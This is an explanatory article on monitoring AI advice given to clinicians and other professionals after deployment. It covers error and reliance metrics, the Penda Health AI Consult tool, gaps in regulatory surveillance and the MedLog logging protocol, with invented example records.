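# Monitoring AI advice to professionals after deployment: recording interactions and measuring errors across many cases

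## Why AI advice has to be checked across many cases

Monitoring AI advice after deployment means recording what an AI system recommends to professionals in their routine work, then measuring across many cases how often the recommendations are wrong and what the professionals do with them. Doctors, lawyers, social workers and financial advisers now receive such recommendations as risk scores, warnings, drafts and answers to questions. Developers commonly test a system before release, but mostly under controlled conditions. After release, the system is used on whatever cases arise, its users are busy, and someone may replace the underlying model with a newer one.

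### An alert at a clinic in Nairobi

Penda Health is a network of 16 primary care clinics in Nairobi that handles more than 1,000 patient visits a day. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that checks these clinicians' notes in the background.

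The tool runs whenever a clinician fills in one of five important fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis, medications) and moves on. The electronic record system then sends a language model the notes so far, a summary of the relevant guidelines and examples of what deserves an alert. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concern and appears as a tick. Yellow means moderate concern and appears as a bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up that the clinician has to view and acknowledge before continuing.

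Korom and colleagues give the example of a clinician who had prescribed an antibiotic that the patient did not need. AI Consult returned a red alert, and the clinician took the drug off the prescription. The tool can interrupt the work but cannot change the treatment, so the clinician still decided whether to prescribe.

A log of this event would include the note as it stood when the model ran, the alert with its reason and suggested action, the clinician's acknowledgement, and the final note. Penda's quality team used similar records in 2024 to review 100 randomly selected cases from an earlier version of the tool. For each case, it had the documentation from before the AI ran, the AI's response and the final documentation. Somebody still has to judge whether the antibiotic was unnecessary, because the log alone does not show this. The same is true of the many visits in which the tool returned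 a green tick and nobody considered the matter further.

### Four numbers, and the table behind them

The *expert* is the professional who receives the AI's recommendation and remains responsible for the decision. A *recommendation* is any AI output meant to inform that decision, so a green tick and a red pop-up both count. A *record* is the stored data on one recommendation, including its inputs, the expert's response and any later outcome. The *reference judgement* is the verdict that reviewers score a recommendation or decision against, and it may come from expert reviewers, a later test or an outcome.

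The measured error rate depends on the standard used for the reference judgement. In early testing, AI Consult gave many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Korom and colleagues say that these alerts were not unreasonable, but that acting on all of them would have changed the clinics' documentation too drastically, so Penda relaxed the threshold. A reviewer using a textbook standard would have accepted many of the early alerts that a reviewer considering the conditions in a crowded Nairobi clinic would have rejected.

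An *override* is an expert's decision not to follow a recommendation they saw. Leaving a yellow bell unopened is therefore not an override, and acknowledging a red pop-up is not the same as following its recommendation.

These terms distinguish quantities that people often confuse. The *AI error rate* is the share of recommendations that are wrong by the reference judgement. The *final error rate* is the share of experts' decisions that are wrong after the AI has given its recommendation. It depends partly on how experts use the advice. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. Harm to the patient or client is distinct from all of these.

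Here is an invented example with 1,000 recommendations, each about a yes-or-no decision.

| | Expert follows the advice | Expert overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right (900)** | 855 right decisions | 45 wrong decisions (under-reliance) |
| **Advice wrong (100)** | 60 wrong decisions (over-reliance) | 40 right decisions (error caught) |

The AI error rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The over-reliance rate is 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations, or 60%, and the under-reliance rate is 45 of the 900 right ones, or 5%. Write *e* for the AI error rate, *o* for over-reliance and *u* for under-reliance, and the final error rate follows:

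final error rate = *e* × *o* + (1 − *e*) × *u* = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 10.5%

These experts catch two in five of the AI's mistakes, but they also reject enough good advice that they do slightly worse than if they had followed the AI every time. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, so rejecting a small share of the right advice causes as many errors as accepting a large share of the wrong advice.

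Now suppose a second group of experts uses the same tool and also overrides 85 recommendations in 1,000, but all 85 are wrong. Their final error rate is 1.5%. The AI error rate and the override rate are the same for both groups, yet the first group makes seven times as many wrong decisions. An institution that knows only these two rates cannot tell which group it employs. It also has to know which recommendations the experts rejected and whether each one was right.

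Real decisions often have more than two options. A doctor can reject the AI's wrong diagnosis and settle on another wrong one, so the bottom right cell can contain errors too. Reports also need to state their denominators. The 60 cases of over-reliance are 60% of the wrong recommendations but only 6% of all recommendations, and a report could give either figure under the same name.

Under-reliance on AI advice deserves as much attention as over-reliance, although most concern is about experts who accept the advice too readily. Penda's review of the earlier version found many cases in which clinicians did not act on feedback that was correct and usable. Timing may explain some of this. Penda at first considered running the check only when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory, but found in testing that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was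 reluctant to take it back.

An unnecessary antibiotic may have no noticeable effect on a patient, and a patient who received the right treatment may still get worse. A count of bad outcomes can therefore miss some errors and include cases where no error occurred. Korom and colleagues measured errors and outcomes separately, by having independent physicians rate the documented decisions and by calling patients afterward to ask how they were. They found fewer clinical errors among clinicians who had the tool, but no statistically significant difference in what patients reported.

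### What one expert can see

Experts can notice a tool's frequent and obvious mistakes by using it. Clinicians noticed AI Consult's excess alerts as soon as they tried it. Experts are less likely to notice rare serious errors this way.

An expert might receive 1,500 AI recommendations a year, or about six per working day. (A clinical officer at Penda probably receives more, since each sees several thousand patients a year by a rough calculation, and the tool can run several times in a visit.) If one tool is seriously wrong in one recommendation per 1,000 and another in three per 1,000, the expert should expect an average of 1.5 serious errors a year from the first and 4.5 from the second. The second tool makes serious errors three times as often, but chance variation in one expert's yearly count can easily hide the difference.

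If the errors occur independently, the yearly count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for rare events. The safer tool will then make three or more serious errors in about 19% of years, and the more dangerous one will make two or fewer in about 17%. An expert who recognised and counted every serious error, and judged a tool dangerous if it made three or more in a year, would still misjudge it about one year in five or six.

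Experts also do not recognise every error. A doctor may never learn that advice was wrong because the patient does not come back. A lawyer may not realise that bad advice contributed to losing a case that any lawyer might have lost. Wrong advice that agrees with an expert's own mistaken opinion looks like confirmation, and a green tick that wrongly reassures the expert gives them nothing specific to question.

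An institution with 300 such experts can tell the two error rates apart much more easily, at least in principle. It handles 450,000 recommendations a year and should expect 450 serious errors at the lower rate or 1,350 at the higher. If errors are again assumed to be independent, the standard deviation of a yearly count is the square root of the expected number, or about 21 and 37 respectively, so chance could not plausibly make one rate look like the other. Real errors come in clusters, because a badly worded prompt or a faulty data feed repeats the same mistake. This makes the counts more variable, but the gap of 900 is wide enough to allow for much more variation.

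These figures count errors that occurred, but an institution only learns of those that somebody recognises and reports. Suppose staff at a hospital with the safer tool recognise and report 30% of its serious errors, while staff at a hospital with the more dangerous tool report 10%. Both hospitals will receive 135 reports. The number of reports depends on both the error rate and the alertness of the staff, and an institution cannot separate the two from the count alone.

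This is one form of *selective verification*, in which the institution learns the truth about only some cases, and which ones depends on the advice or on the expert's suspicion. One remedy is the *random audit*, in which expert reviewers examine records chosen at random, with known probabilities of selection, whether or not anyone complained about them.

The rarer an error is, the more cases an audit needs to detect it. In Penda's review of 100 cases, one visit had too little documentation to judge, and the reviewers found no unsafe output in the other 99. This suggests that unsafe outputs were not common. But if three outputs in 1,000 were seriously wrong, a random sample of 99 would contain none of them about three times in four. Penda treated the result as grounds for developing and testing the tool further, which seems reasonable.

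### How little monitoring there is

Most of the counts come from medical devices in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes lists and summaries of what it has cleared. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. They took the figure from a review that Muralidharan and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* in October 2024, so it is about two years old. The review covered gaps in reporting, so a manufacturer may have a plan that the public documents omit. It may also have a plan that it never carries out.

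*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 AI devices that the agency authorised in 2024, of which 16.7% had a reported predetermined change control plan. Such a plan sets out in advance how the manufacturer intends to modify the model and check the changes. This more recent figure measures something slightly different from the 9%, so comparing the two doesn't show that surveillance has increased.

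The FDA's database of adverse events cannot be relied on to reveal harm from AI devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines the reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 through 2023 and finds much of the data missing and much of the rest inaccurate, vague or misleading. The database also does not record whether the data used to train and validate a model resembled the patients it is now used on. The study counts a mismatch between them among the most significant risks.

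Low numbers of reported problems are hard to interpret. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had reported adverse events after reaching the market and 5.8% were recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. This could mean that the AI devices are safer or that people are missing their errors. A wrong score that a doctor accepts is much harder to recognise as a device failure than a broken instrument.

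Direct evidence on patients is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death, illness or readmission. Devices without a trial lack a measured baseline for later monitoring.

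Less is documented about what hospitals do themselves. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, reports a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. The claim deserves some caution because Yesil's article is very short and does not name the review. Twelve studies is also a small sample, and teams writing up a launch may have left out what they did later.

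Some large health systems monitor their AI tools. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* describes two of them. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI and a dedicated team that tests the higher-risk tools before deployment and monitors them afterwards. Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in production and adds a dozen or more a month. Until recently, it kept its inventory in spreadsheets and relied partly on vendors' performance reports, which covered one feature each and were difficult to compare. Both systems now use a commercial platform because the manual work had become too much. Both are also well resourced and were willing to talk to a trade publication, so they are unlikely to be typical.

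None of this carries over to law firms or welfare offices. The broadest account across sectors is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops, which brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It catalogues what practitioners find difficult, so it doesn't estimate how many organisations monitor their systems.

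The report sorts monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operational: does it provide consistent service across its infrastructure?
- human factors: how do people and the system interact, and are the outputs transparent and of high quality?
- security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it meet the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
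- large-scale impacts: what are its wide downstream effects on people?

The AI error rate belongs under functionality, and over-reliance and under-reliance belong under human factors. The final error rate does not clearly fit under any of the six headings, because the report covers only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, while the expert makes the final decision. An institution could carefully fill in all six headings and still not know how often its staff decide wrongly.

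Some of the gaps described in the report apply under every heading. Practitioners lack trusted guidelines for methods and tools, and they do not share information well. For example, a developer may not know how customers use its model unless they monitor that use and report back. Funding and qualified staff are also scarce. Participants also worried about how to sustain human review as systems spread quickly, and how to combine it with a *model judge*, an AI model that scores records in place of a human reviewer.

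Under functionality, the main obstacle is that verified answers for real cases, which would serve as reference judgements, come late, cost a lot or never arrive. Without them it is hard to establish a baseline or to detect *drift*, a change over time in the cases, the users or the model that alters performance. Under large-scale impacts, Rao and colleagues cite harm that is spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". For example, if a score rated one group of applicants slightly too low, neither an individual applicant nor the official reading the score would have grounds to suspect an error.

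Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that the subject may be underexplored. Participants wanted to know how users change their behavior as they get used to a system. They doubted that asking users would be enough, because people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. They also thought that organisations do too little with the usage data their systems already collect.

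## What to record about each piece of advice

Hospital computer systems already log who opened which chart and when. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, note that these audit logs do not record the use of AI models. An AI vendor may keep its own logs, but it probably chose their contents for other purposes, such as billing or finding software faults. An institution that wants error rates should therefore decide which questions it wants answered, then choose the fields needed to answer them. One missing field can make a calculation impossible, and it usually cannot be filled in afterwards.

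### Working back from the questions

To measure the AI's error rate, a reviewer needs the exact input and output. The final version of a patient's file is a poor substitute for the input, because clinicians keep adding to it. A reviewer who reads the final file may fault the AI for ignoring a blood result that arrived hours after it gave its advice.

The records should also include runs in which the AI raised no concern. In Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged predictions from a model that uses a pulse sensor to predict worsening tetanus. The system created a record only when the predicted probability crossed 50%. An analyst can study false alarms in such records, but a gap could mean that the patient was stable, the model missed a deterioration, or the model was not running.

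Measuring the final error rate requires recording the expert's final decision in a form that a reviewer can score. It also helps to record what the expert knew that the AI did not, because a clinician who has examined the patient may have a good reason to reject advice that looks right from the record alone.

Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires proof that the advice appeared on the expert's screen, and a record of the expert's view before and after seeing it. AI systems generate many outputs that nobody sees. At the University Hospital of Bern, a model called BEACON recalculates intensive care patients' risk of circulatory and respiratory failure every five minutes. After an alarm, the system suppresses further alarms for a while, and the hospital later stopped notifying doctors of alerts from the first hour after admission. An analyst who counted every unanswered high score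 as an override would wrongly include warnings that doctors never received.

Measuring harm requires linking the advice to outcomes, which may appear months later in another institution's files. The record therefore needs a patient or client identifier that will still match those files.

### The nine fields of MedLog

Noori and colleagues propose *MedLog*, an open protocol that creates one structured record for each use of a medical AI model. They compare it to syslog, the protocol with which network devices send event messages to a central server. A MedLog record has nine fields:

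- header: the times at which the system retrieved the inputs and called the model, server identifiers, a unique event identifier and the version of the protocol
- model: the model's identifier and version, references to its documentation, and any databases it searches
- user: the process that called the model and, where possible, the person behind it
- target: the patient, insurance claim or other subject of the output
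- inputs: the data or, for a language model, the prompt, instructions and relevant settings
- artifacts: intermediate material, such as retrieved documents, reasoning traces and estimates of uncertainty
- outputs: whatever the system intends people to read, such as a score, a draft or an explanation
- outcomes: clinicians' later actions and what happened to the patient
- feedback: ratings or comments from users

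Some of these fields need stricter rules if the records will be used to measure reliance. The user field only has to identify the process that called the model, so a valid record could list a scheduling program and no clinician. Noori and colleagues note that attributing a call to one clinician is easier in outpatient care than on a hospital ward, where a team shares the work. If one doctor on a ward sees the alert and another signs the order, the record should identify both.

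The model field should also record more than the model's name. When Penda relaxed the threshold for red alerts in AI Consult, it could have changed the tool's error rate without changing the underlying language model. It is sensible to give each combination of model, prompt, threshold and reference documents its own version number.

### Building a record from messages

A program sends each MedLog record to a collector as a series of messages, through a write-only channel. It sends the first when the model call starts, with the header, model, user, target and inputs. Later messages refer to the same event identifier and add the artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback as these become available.

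The first message is sent before the model answers, so a failed call still leaves a record and can be counted in the denominator of the error rate. Without these records, a tool that tends to crash on long, complicated files would look more reliable than it is, because the hardest cases would be missing from its error rate. It would be wise to log an explicit error code too, since a missing output could also mean that a message was lost.

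The same design allows a hospital to add outcomes months later. The hospital can match them to the original event through a clinician's statement, an automated query or closeness in time. Noori and colleagues recommend storing how strong each link is. A blood test shortly after an alarm doesn't prove that the alarm prompted the test, because the doctor may have noticed the patient's decline independently.

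Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification* turns the design into five types of message: the start of a run, an internal artifact, content shown to a human user, an outcome, and explicit feedback. The specification is at version 0.0.1 and is somewhat unclear about how to link these messages. Noori and colleagues describe later messages that refer back to the first message's event identifier, but the specification defines that identifier as unique to each event and provides a separate parent identifier for "the event this one expands on". Two hospitals could link their messages differently and both believe they were following MedLog, so each should write down its linking rule before it starts collecting data.

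### Agents that work in several steps

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, calling models and other tools. Suppose a lawyer asks an agent for recent cases on a point of employment law. The agent plans the search, writes a database query, summarises six judgments and drafts an answer. It has made nine model calls to give the lawyer one recommendation.

MedLog gives each call its own event identifier and lets all nine share a *run identifier*. Parent identifiers connect each call to the one it builds on. If the answer relies on a judgment that a higher court has overruled, a reviewer can trace the run back and check whether the later ruling was missing from the search results, left out of a summary or not used in the final draft.

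The run identifier also prevents a counting mistake in the error rate. If eight of the nine calls went well and the final draft was wrong, one record in nine contains an error, but the lawyer's only recommendation was wrong. Records can far outnumber recommendations, as they do at a hospital system in San Diego that uses a language model for reporting on sepsis care. Each time the system asks a question about part of a patient's notes, it samples seven answers and takes a majority vote. Noori and colleagues collected 3,766 records from it for only 48 patients. An institution should mark each event whose output reached the expert and use only those events as the denominator.

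This part of MedLog has less evidence behind it than the rest. Noori and colleagues say future work should demonstrate the logging of agentic systems.

### Where MedLog falls short of the task

MedLog has to serve many purposes, including finding software faults, supporting public health research and measuring how experts use advice. It has no separate fields for several of the items needed for the last of these.

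| What the institution needs | Where MedLog can hold it | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input and output | Inputs, outputs | Version of the prompt and alert threshold |
| Whether the expert saw the advice | Outputs; traces from the health record's audit log under outcomes | Time of display, as reported by the expert's screen, and any acknowledgement |
| First judgement | Inputs, if the AI checks the expert's draft | A separate entry with a time before the display |
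| Final decision | Outcomes | A coded decision, its time and who made it |
| Reason for an override | Feedback | A coded reason, with an optional comment |
| Reference judgement | No dedicated field | The verdict, the reviewers, and the record's probability of selection for audit |

Whether the advice was displayed is the easiest item to record incorrectly. Noori and colleagues define outputs as those "intended for human users", but a server can log an intended output when nobody has the page open. The specification's message for content shown to a user would be better evidence if the expert's screen triggered it, though it would prove only that the text appeared. An acknowledged pop-up is somewhat stronger evidence that someone read the text.

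A first judgement exists only if the expert forms one before the advice arrives. AI Consult's inputs contain the clinician's view because the clinician writes the note first, but by the second alert in a visit, the note may already reflect the first alert. If a risk score appears as soon as a caseworker opens a file, there is no first judgement to log unless the institution asks the caseworker to record a view beforehand.

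Clicks are a poor measure of decisions. In the Ho Chi Minh City pilot, the software labelled an alert "handled" if someone interacted with it and "ignored" otherwise, and stored the label as feedback. The alerts went to a study clinician who was not treating the patients, so neither label indicates whether the advice changed anyone's care.

*CDS Hooks*, a specification from the health data standards organisation HL7, offers a partial model for the missing fields. It specifies how to connect decision support to health records and how the record system can report what happened to each recommendation. The format in HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* includes the outcome, either "accepted" or "overridden", and the time at which the user acted. An accepted outcome must identify the suggestion that the user accepted. An override reason can contain a code, a comment or both.

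Giving a reason is optional, however. Vetter (2020), in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, explains that a system can report "overridden" when a user views a card and dismisses it without saying why. The clinician may still have followed the advice by closing the card and then entering the suggested drug by hand, so the institution has to record the final decision separately.

### A clinician's record

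In an invented case, a clinician treating a urinary infection drafts a prescription for the antibiotic co-trimoxazole. The patient also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and co-trimoxazole can dangerously increase its effect. An AI tool warns of this and suggests another antibiotic, nitrofurantoin. The patient's kidneys work too poorly for that drug, but the tool does not receive the hospital letter containing the kidney result. The clinician prescribes cefalexin instead.

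| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header | Event 4f81; inputs retrieved 3 March 2026, 10:42:06; model called 10:42:07; protocol version 1.0 |
| Model | Prescription checker 2.3: language model of 11 February, prompt 14, drug interaction list of January |
| User | Prescribing software, on behalf of clinician C-118 |
| Target | Patient P-20954 |
| Inputs | Draft note, draft prescription and current drugs at 10:42:06; no kidney result |
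| Artifacts | Retrieved entry on warfarin and co-trimoxazole |
| Outputs | Red alert: co-trimoxazole increases the effect of warfarin; prescribe nitrofurantoin instead |
| Display (added) | Pop-up on screen 10:42:10; acknowledged 10:42:31 |
| First judgement (added) | Co-trimoxazole, entered 10:41:55 |
| Final decision (added) | Cefalexin, signed by C-118 at 10:44:02 |
| Response and reason (added) | Warning followed, replacement rejected. Code: AI lacked information. Comment: "Poor kidney function, see hospital letter" |
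| Outcomes | 9 March: blood clotting within target range. 2 April: no bleeding on file. Link: same patient, within 30 days; cause not established |
| Feedback | None |
| Reference judgement (added) | 20 April: two reviewers find the warning right and the replacement wrong. Random audit, selection probability 1 in 50 |

A field that allowed only "accepted" or "overridden" could not represent this case, because "accepted" would hide the unsuitable suggestion and "overridden" would hide that the warning helped. The inputs also show that the suggestion was wrong because the kidney result never reached the tool, so the clinic should probably fix the data feed before it considers replacing the model.

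Without the model version, the clinic could not use the record to estimate any particular version's error rate. If the vendor had updated the tool that week, reviewers could still judge the suggestion wrong, but they would not know which version had made it.

Without the entry showing that the alert was displayed, the record would be useless for measuring reliance. The clinician changed the prescription within about two minutes, apparently in response to the alert, but the final decision would be the same if the pop-up had failed to load and a pharmacist had phoned.

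### A caseworker's record

Another invented record is set in a welfare office, where an AI tool reads applications for housing support and recommends a decision as soon as the caseworker opens the file. MedLog is a medical protocol, but its fields also work here, with a case number in place of the patient.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Header and model | Event 90c2; 14 January 2026, 14:10:03; eligibility assistant 5.1, rules of 1 January |
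| User and target | Caseworker W-32; case 7731 |
| Inputs | Application form and two bank statements, by document number and version |
| Outputs | Refuse: savings of 17,400 exceed the limit of 16,000 |
| Display (added) | On screen from 14:10:05 to 14:10:48 |
| First judgement (added) | None; recommendation appeared when the file opened |
| Final decision (added) | Refused, 14:12:20 |
| Outcomes | 18 June: appeal panel reverses the refusal, because 4,000 of the savings was compensation that the rules exclude |

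The office can use the appeal panel's ruling as the reference judgement, and by that standard both the recommendation and the caseworker's decision were wrong. The office can count this as a case of following wrong advice, but it cannot tell whether the advice caused the mistake, because the caseworker might have overlooked the compensation anyway.

Without the display entry, the office could not count the case as over-reliance, because the caseworker might have worked from the paper file and made the same mistake without seeing the recommendation. If the office had not recorded the version, it could do little with the June ruling, because it might have installed two updates since January and would not know which version of the rules to examine or which other refusals to reopen.

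### Full content or references

A record can contain the input itself or a reference to where it is stored. References save space and leave sensitive material in the system that already protects it. In the Bern pilot, each record pointed to cells in the hospital's database, which kept changes to the working system small. Noori and colleagues also suggest that the health record hold the AI outputs that inform care, with only a pointer to them in MedLog.

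If a clinician corrects a note after the AI has used it, an ordinary reference to the note may lead the reviewer to the corrected text, which the AI never received. Moving to new software can also break old references. The Bern hospital changed its data management system in 2024, before the pilot, and the team had to revise how it mapped the data.

The record can point to a fixed version of the input document, or it can use a *content-addressed reference*, which a program computes from the document's content so that a changed document no longer matches. Neither helps if somebody deletes the original. Where the source system does not preserve old versions, it is safer to copy the input into the record.

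### How much detail to keep, and for how long

Noori and colleagues estimate that MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes of data a day in one hospital. They therefore allow compact records for routine monitoring and detailed traces for cases that someone may need to reconstruct. Most of the difference between the two is in the optional artifacts field. A hospital might collect traces continuously during a pilot or after a major update, and later only for a random sample or for cases that look risky.

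For settings with little infrastructure, Noori and colleagues suggest a minimal record with only the header, model and outputs. This is enough to count red alerts by model version, but reviewers also need the inputs, or a working reference to them, to judge whether the alerts were correct and calculate an error rate. Measuring reliance also requires the added fields.

They also describe tiered retention, which keeps long-term summaries for longer than the detailed artifacts. An institution could, for example, keep the identifiers, version, display, decisions and outcome for several years, but delete reasoning traces after a few months. It should keep the inputs and outputs at least until the reference judgement is likely to arrive. If the welfare office had deleted its inputs after 90 days, it would have had nothing to compare with the appeal ruling when it arrived in June. Legal duties may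 lengthen or shorten these periods.

Keeping detail only for risky cases is another form of selective verification. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss slow failures in cases that look routine. To avoid this, the institution can choose a random sample of records as it creates them and keep those in full.

### General logging standards

Standards bodies are preparing rules for AI logging in every sector. The main international text is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it describes common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. A companion European draft standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to support the EU AI Act.

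Both standards are recent. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft and the European companion was out for comment. DIN, the German standards body, refers to the international text as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page *Artificial intelligence*, but still lists the European version as a final draft. The year in the label suggests publication this year but does not confirm it.

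The companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is primarily for organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. It covers events used to monitor a system after release and events that help the organisation using the system to monitor it. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, says the draft relies on risk management to identify which events to log. Two products could therefore both comply but log different events. The draft's table of contents mentions people involved in review only in the part on remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance.

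A compliant product might not record what experts thought before they saw the advice or what they decided afterwards. A hospital, law firm or welfare office that wants a record of the display time, the first judgement, the final decision and the reason for any override should require it in the contract with the vendor.

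## Collecting the records without adding to experts' work

An expert who receives 1,500 recommendations a year and answers one ten-second question about each will spend just over four hours a year on it. For 300 experts, that is 1,250 hours, and people in a hurry will probably start clicking whichever answer closes the question fastest. Software that experts already use can supply most of the fields in a record, so it makes sense to start there and ask experts only for information that no software can capture.

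### What software can capture by itself

The method that takes the least work is a *gateway*, a server between the institution's applications and the AI models. It stores a copy of each request, passes the request to the model, and stores the answer with the time and the model version. A product can also store these records itself. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes Hyperscribe, a Canvas Medical agent that turns the audio of a consultation into entries in the patient's chart. When audit logging is on, Hyperscribe stores the prompts, responses, timing and model settings. Penda's clinical leaders can look through the inputs, alerts and final notes for more than 8,000 model calls a day.

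Such logs can reveal faults that no user would report. Doctors in the Bern intensive care unit complained that BEACON raised too many alarms just after admission, and Noori and colleagues found from the records that 16.5% of its alarms came in the first hour. They also found a fault that nobody could see at the bedside, a fall in predicted risk as a patient's latest laboratory results got older, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours.

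A gateway records what went into the model and what came out, but not whether anyone read the answer. It also misses calls that a vendor's servers send directly to a model. Some applications send every call from one shared account, so the institution has to identify the expert from another source.

The record system's audit log can fill some of these gaps. An analyst can match its entries for opened files and signed orders with the gateway's entries by patient and time. An open file doesn't prove that anyone read the advice in it, and the matching depends on accurate clocks. If the audit log's clock runs 40 seconds slow, a prescription signed 30 seconds after an alert will seem to come before it, and the analyst will conclude that the alert had no effect.

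When the AI writes a draft, the expert's edits are another source of data that takes no extra work to produce. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before they were sent. Researchers often measure the changes by *edit distance*, usually the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the draft into the final text. Edit distance is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg takes one insertion, while replacing a stiff greeting with a friendly one might take thirty edits. Counting changes to drugs, doses, dates and amounts separately from changes of wording would be more useful.

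An unedited draft is harder to interpret, because the expert may have checked it carefully or sent it unread. HealthDay (2026) reports that Abridge, which sells note-taking software (an AI scribe) to hospitals, monitors clinicians' edits, star ratings and written comments. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, said he and his colleagues end up correcting the software's notes, while safety researchers worry that other clinicians may not catch the errors. A count of edits would include Boyer's corrections but not the errors that other clinicians missed.

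The share of drafts that experts use is also easy to count, but it depends heavily on who the experts are. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, a better prompt did not raise the share once the analysis accounted for provider type. The share rose from 18% to 36% only after 17 nurses had joined and the hospital had given more training, so someone who saw only the two percentages might well have credited the prompt.

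Software can also time the gap between display and decision. An expert who responds to a 60-word warning within one second can't have read it all. A long gap is ambiguous, because the expert may have been considering the advice, examining the patient or answering the phone. Timing the whole visit doesn't remove the ambiguity. Korom and colleagues found that visits took a median of 16.4 minutes for clinicians with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes for those without, and thought the extra time was spent resolving alerts. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that began in Penda's clinics a few days after that study ended. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The two studies may have measured the start and end of a visit differently, so an institution should write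 down its own definition before comparing visit times.

### When the tool should run

An advice tool creates a record only when it runs. The first version of AI Consult ran only when a clinician clicked a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of visits in 2024 (56,050 of 258,106) and often skipped it when a case looked familiar or they felt confident. The log therefore contained no advice for many visits in which a clinician was confident but wrong, and a safety check would probably help most in those visits.

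Penda made the second version run automatically. Checking the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy came too late, because the clinician had often explained the plan by then. Checking too early would have flagged problems in notes the clinician was still writing. After several attempts, Penda set the model to run when the clinician finishes typing in an important field and leaves it. At that point the entry is usually complete, and the clinician can still change the plan without embarrassment.

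In testing, this trigger created a loop. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was halfway through the clinical notes, acknowledging it made the software send the unfinished notes to the model for checking. The model rated them inadequate and returned another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Engineers ended the loop by no longer counting acknowledgements as triggers. Without that change, the loop would also have spoiled the records by filling them with red alerts about unfinished notes.

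Penda dealt with most of the other unnecessary alerts by rewriting the prompt. It relaxed the threshold for gaps in the patient's history but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, which clinicians need to choose tests and make a diagnosis. After hearing from clinicians in surveys and online discussions, Penda also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics do not offer.

Other changes reduced waiting. Clinicians had been pausing in case an alert was on its way, so Penda added the green tick to show that the check was complete. Staff who watched clinicians found that the tool had slowed because so many people were using it at once, and engineers brought the average response time below three seconds. Some clinicians still wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Alerts triggered by typing came too late for those visits, so Penda coached the clinicians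 to write their notes while the patient was with them.

An automatic trigger also makes the number of records depend on how often people revise their entries. A clinician who returns to the diagnosis field three times can generate three checks on one diagnosis. An institution that compares clinicians should therefore count visits or decisions, because counting model calls would give more weight to those who revise their notes often.

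### Acknowledgements and rating buttons

A required acknowledgement takes the expert a second or two and shows that somebody responded to the pop-up. Penda did not track acknowledgements early in the rollout, when red alerts were also not reliably visible. During that period, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had returned several red alerts recommending oxygen and another assessment of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts. A logged acknowledgement would have made this much easier to determine. Still, people who have to dismiss many pop-ups learn to do it without reading them, so it is better to require acknowledgement only for serious warnings.

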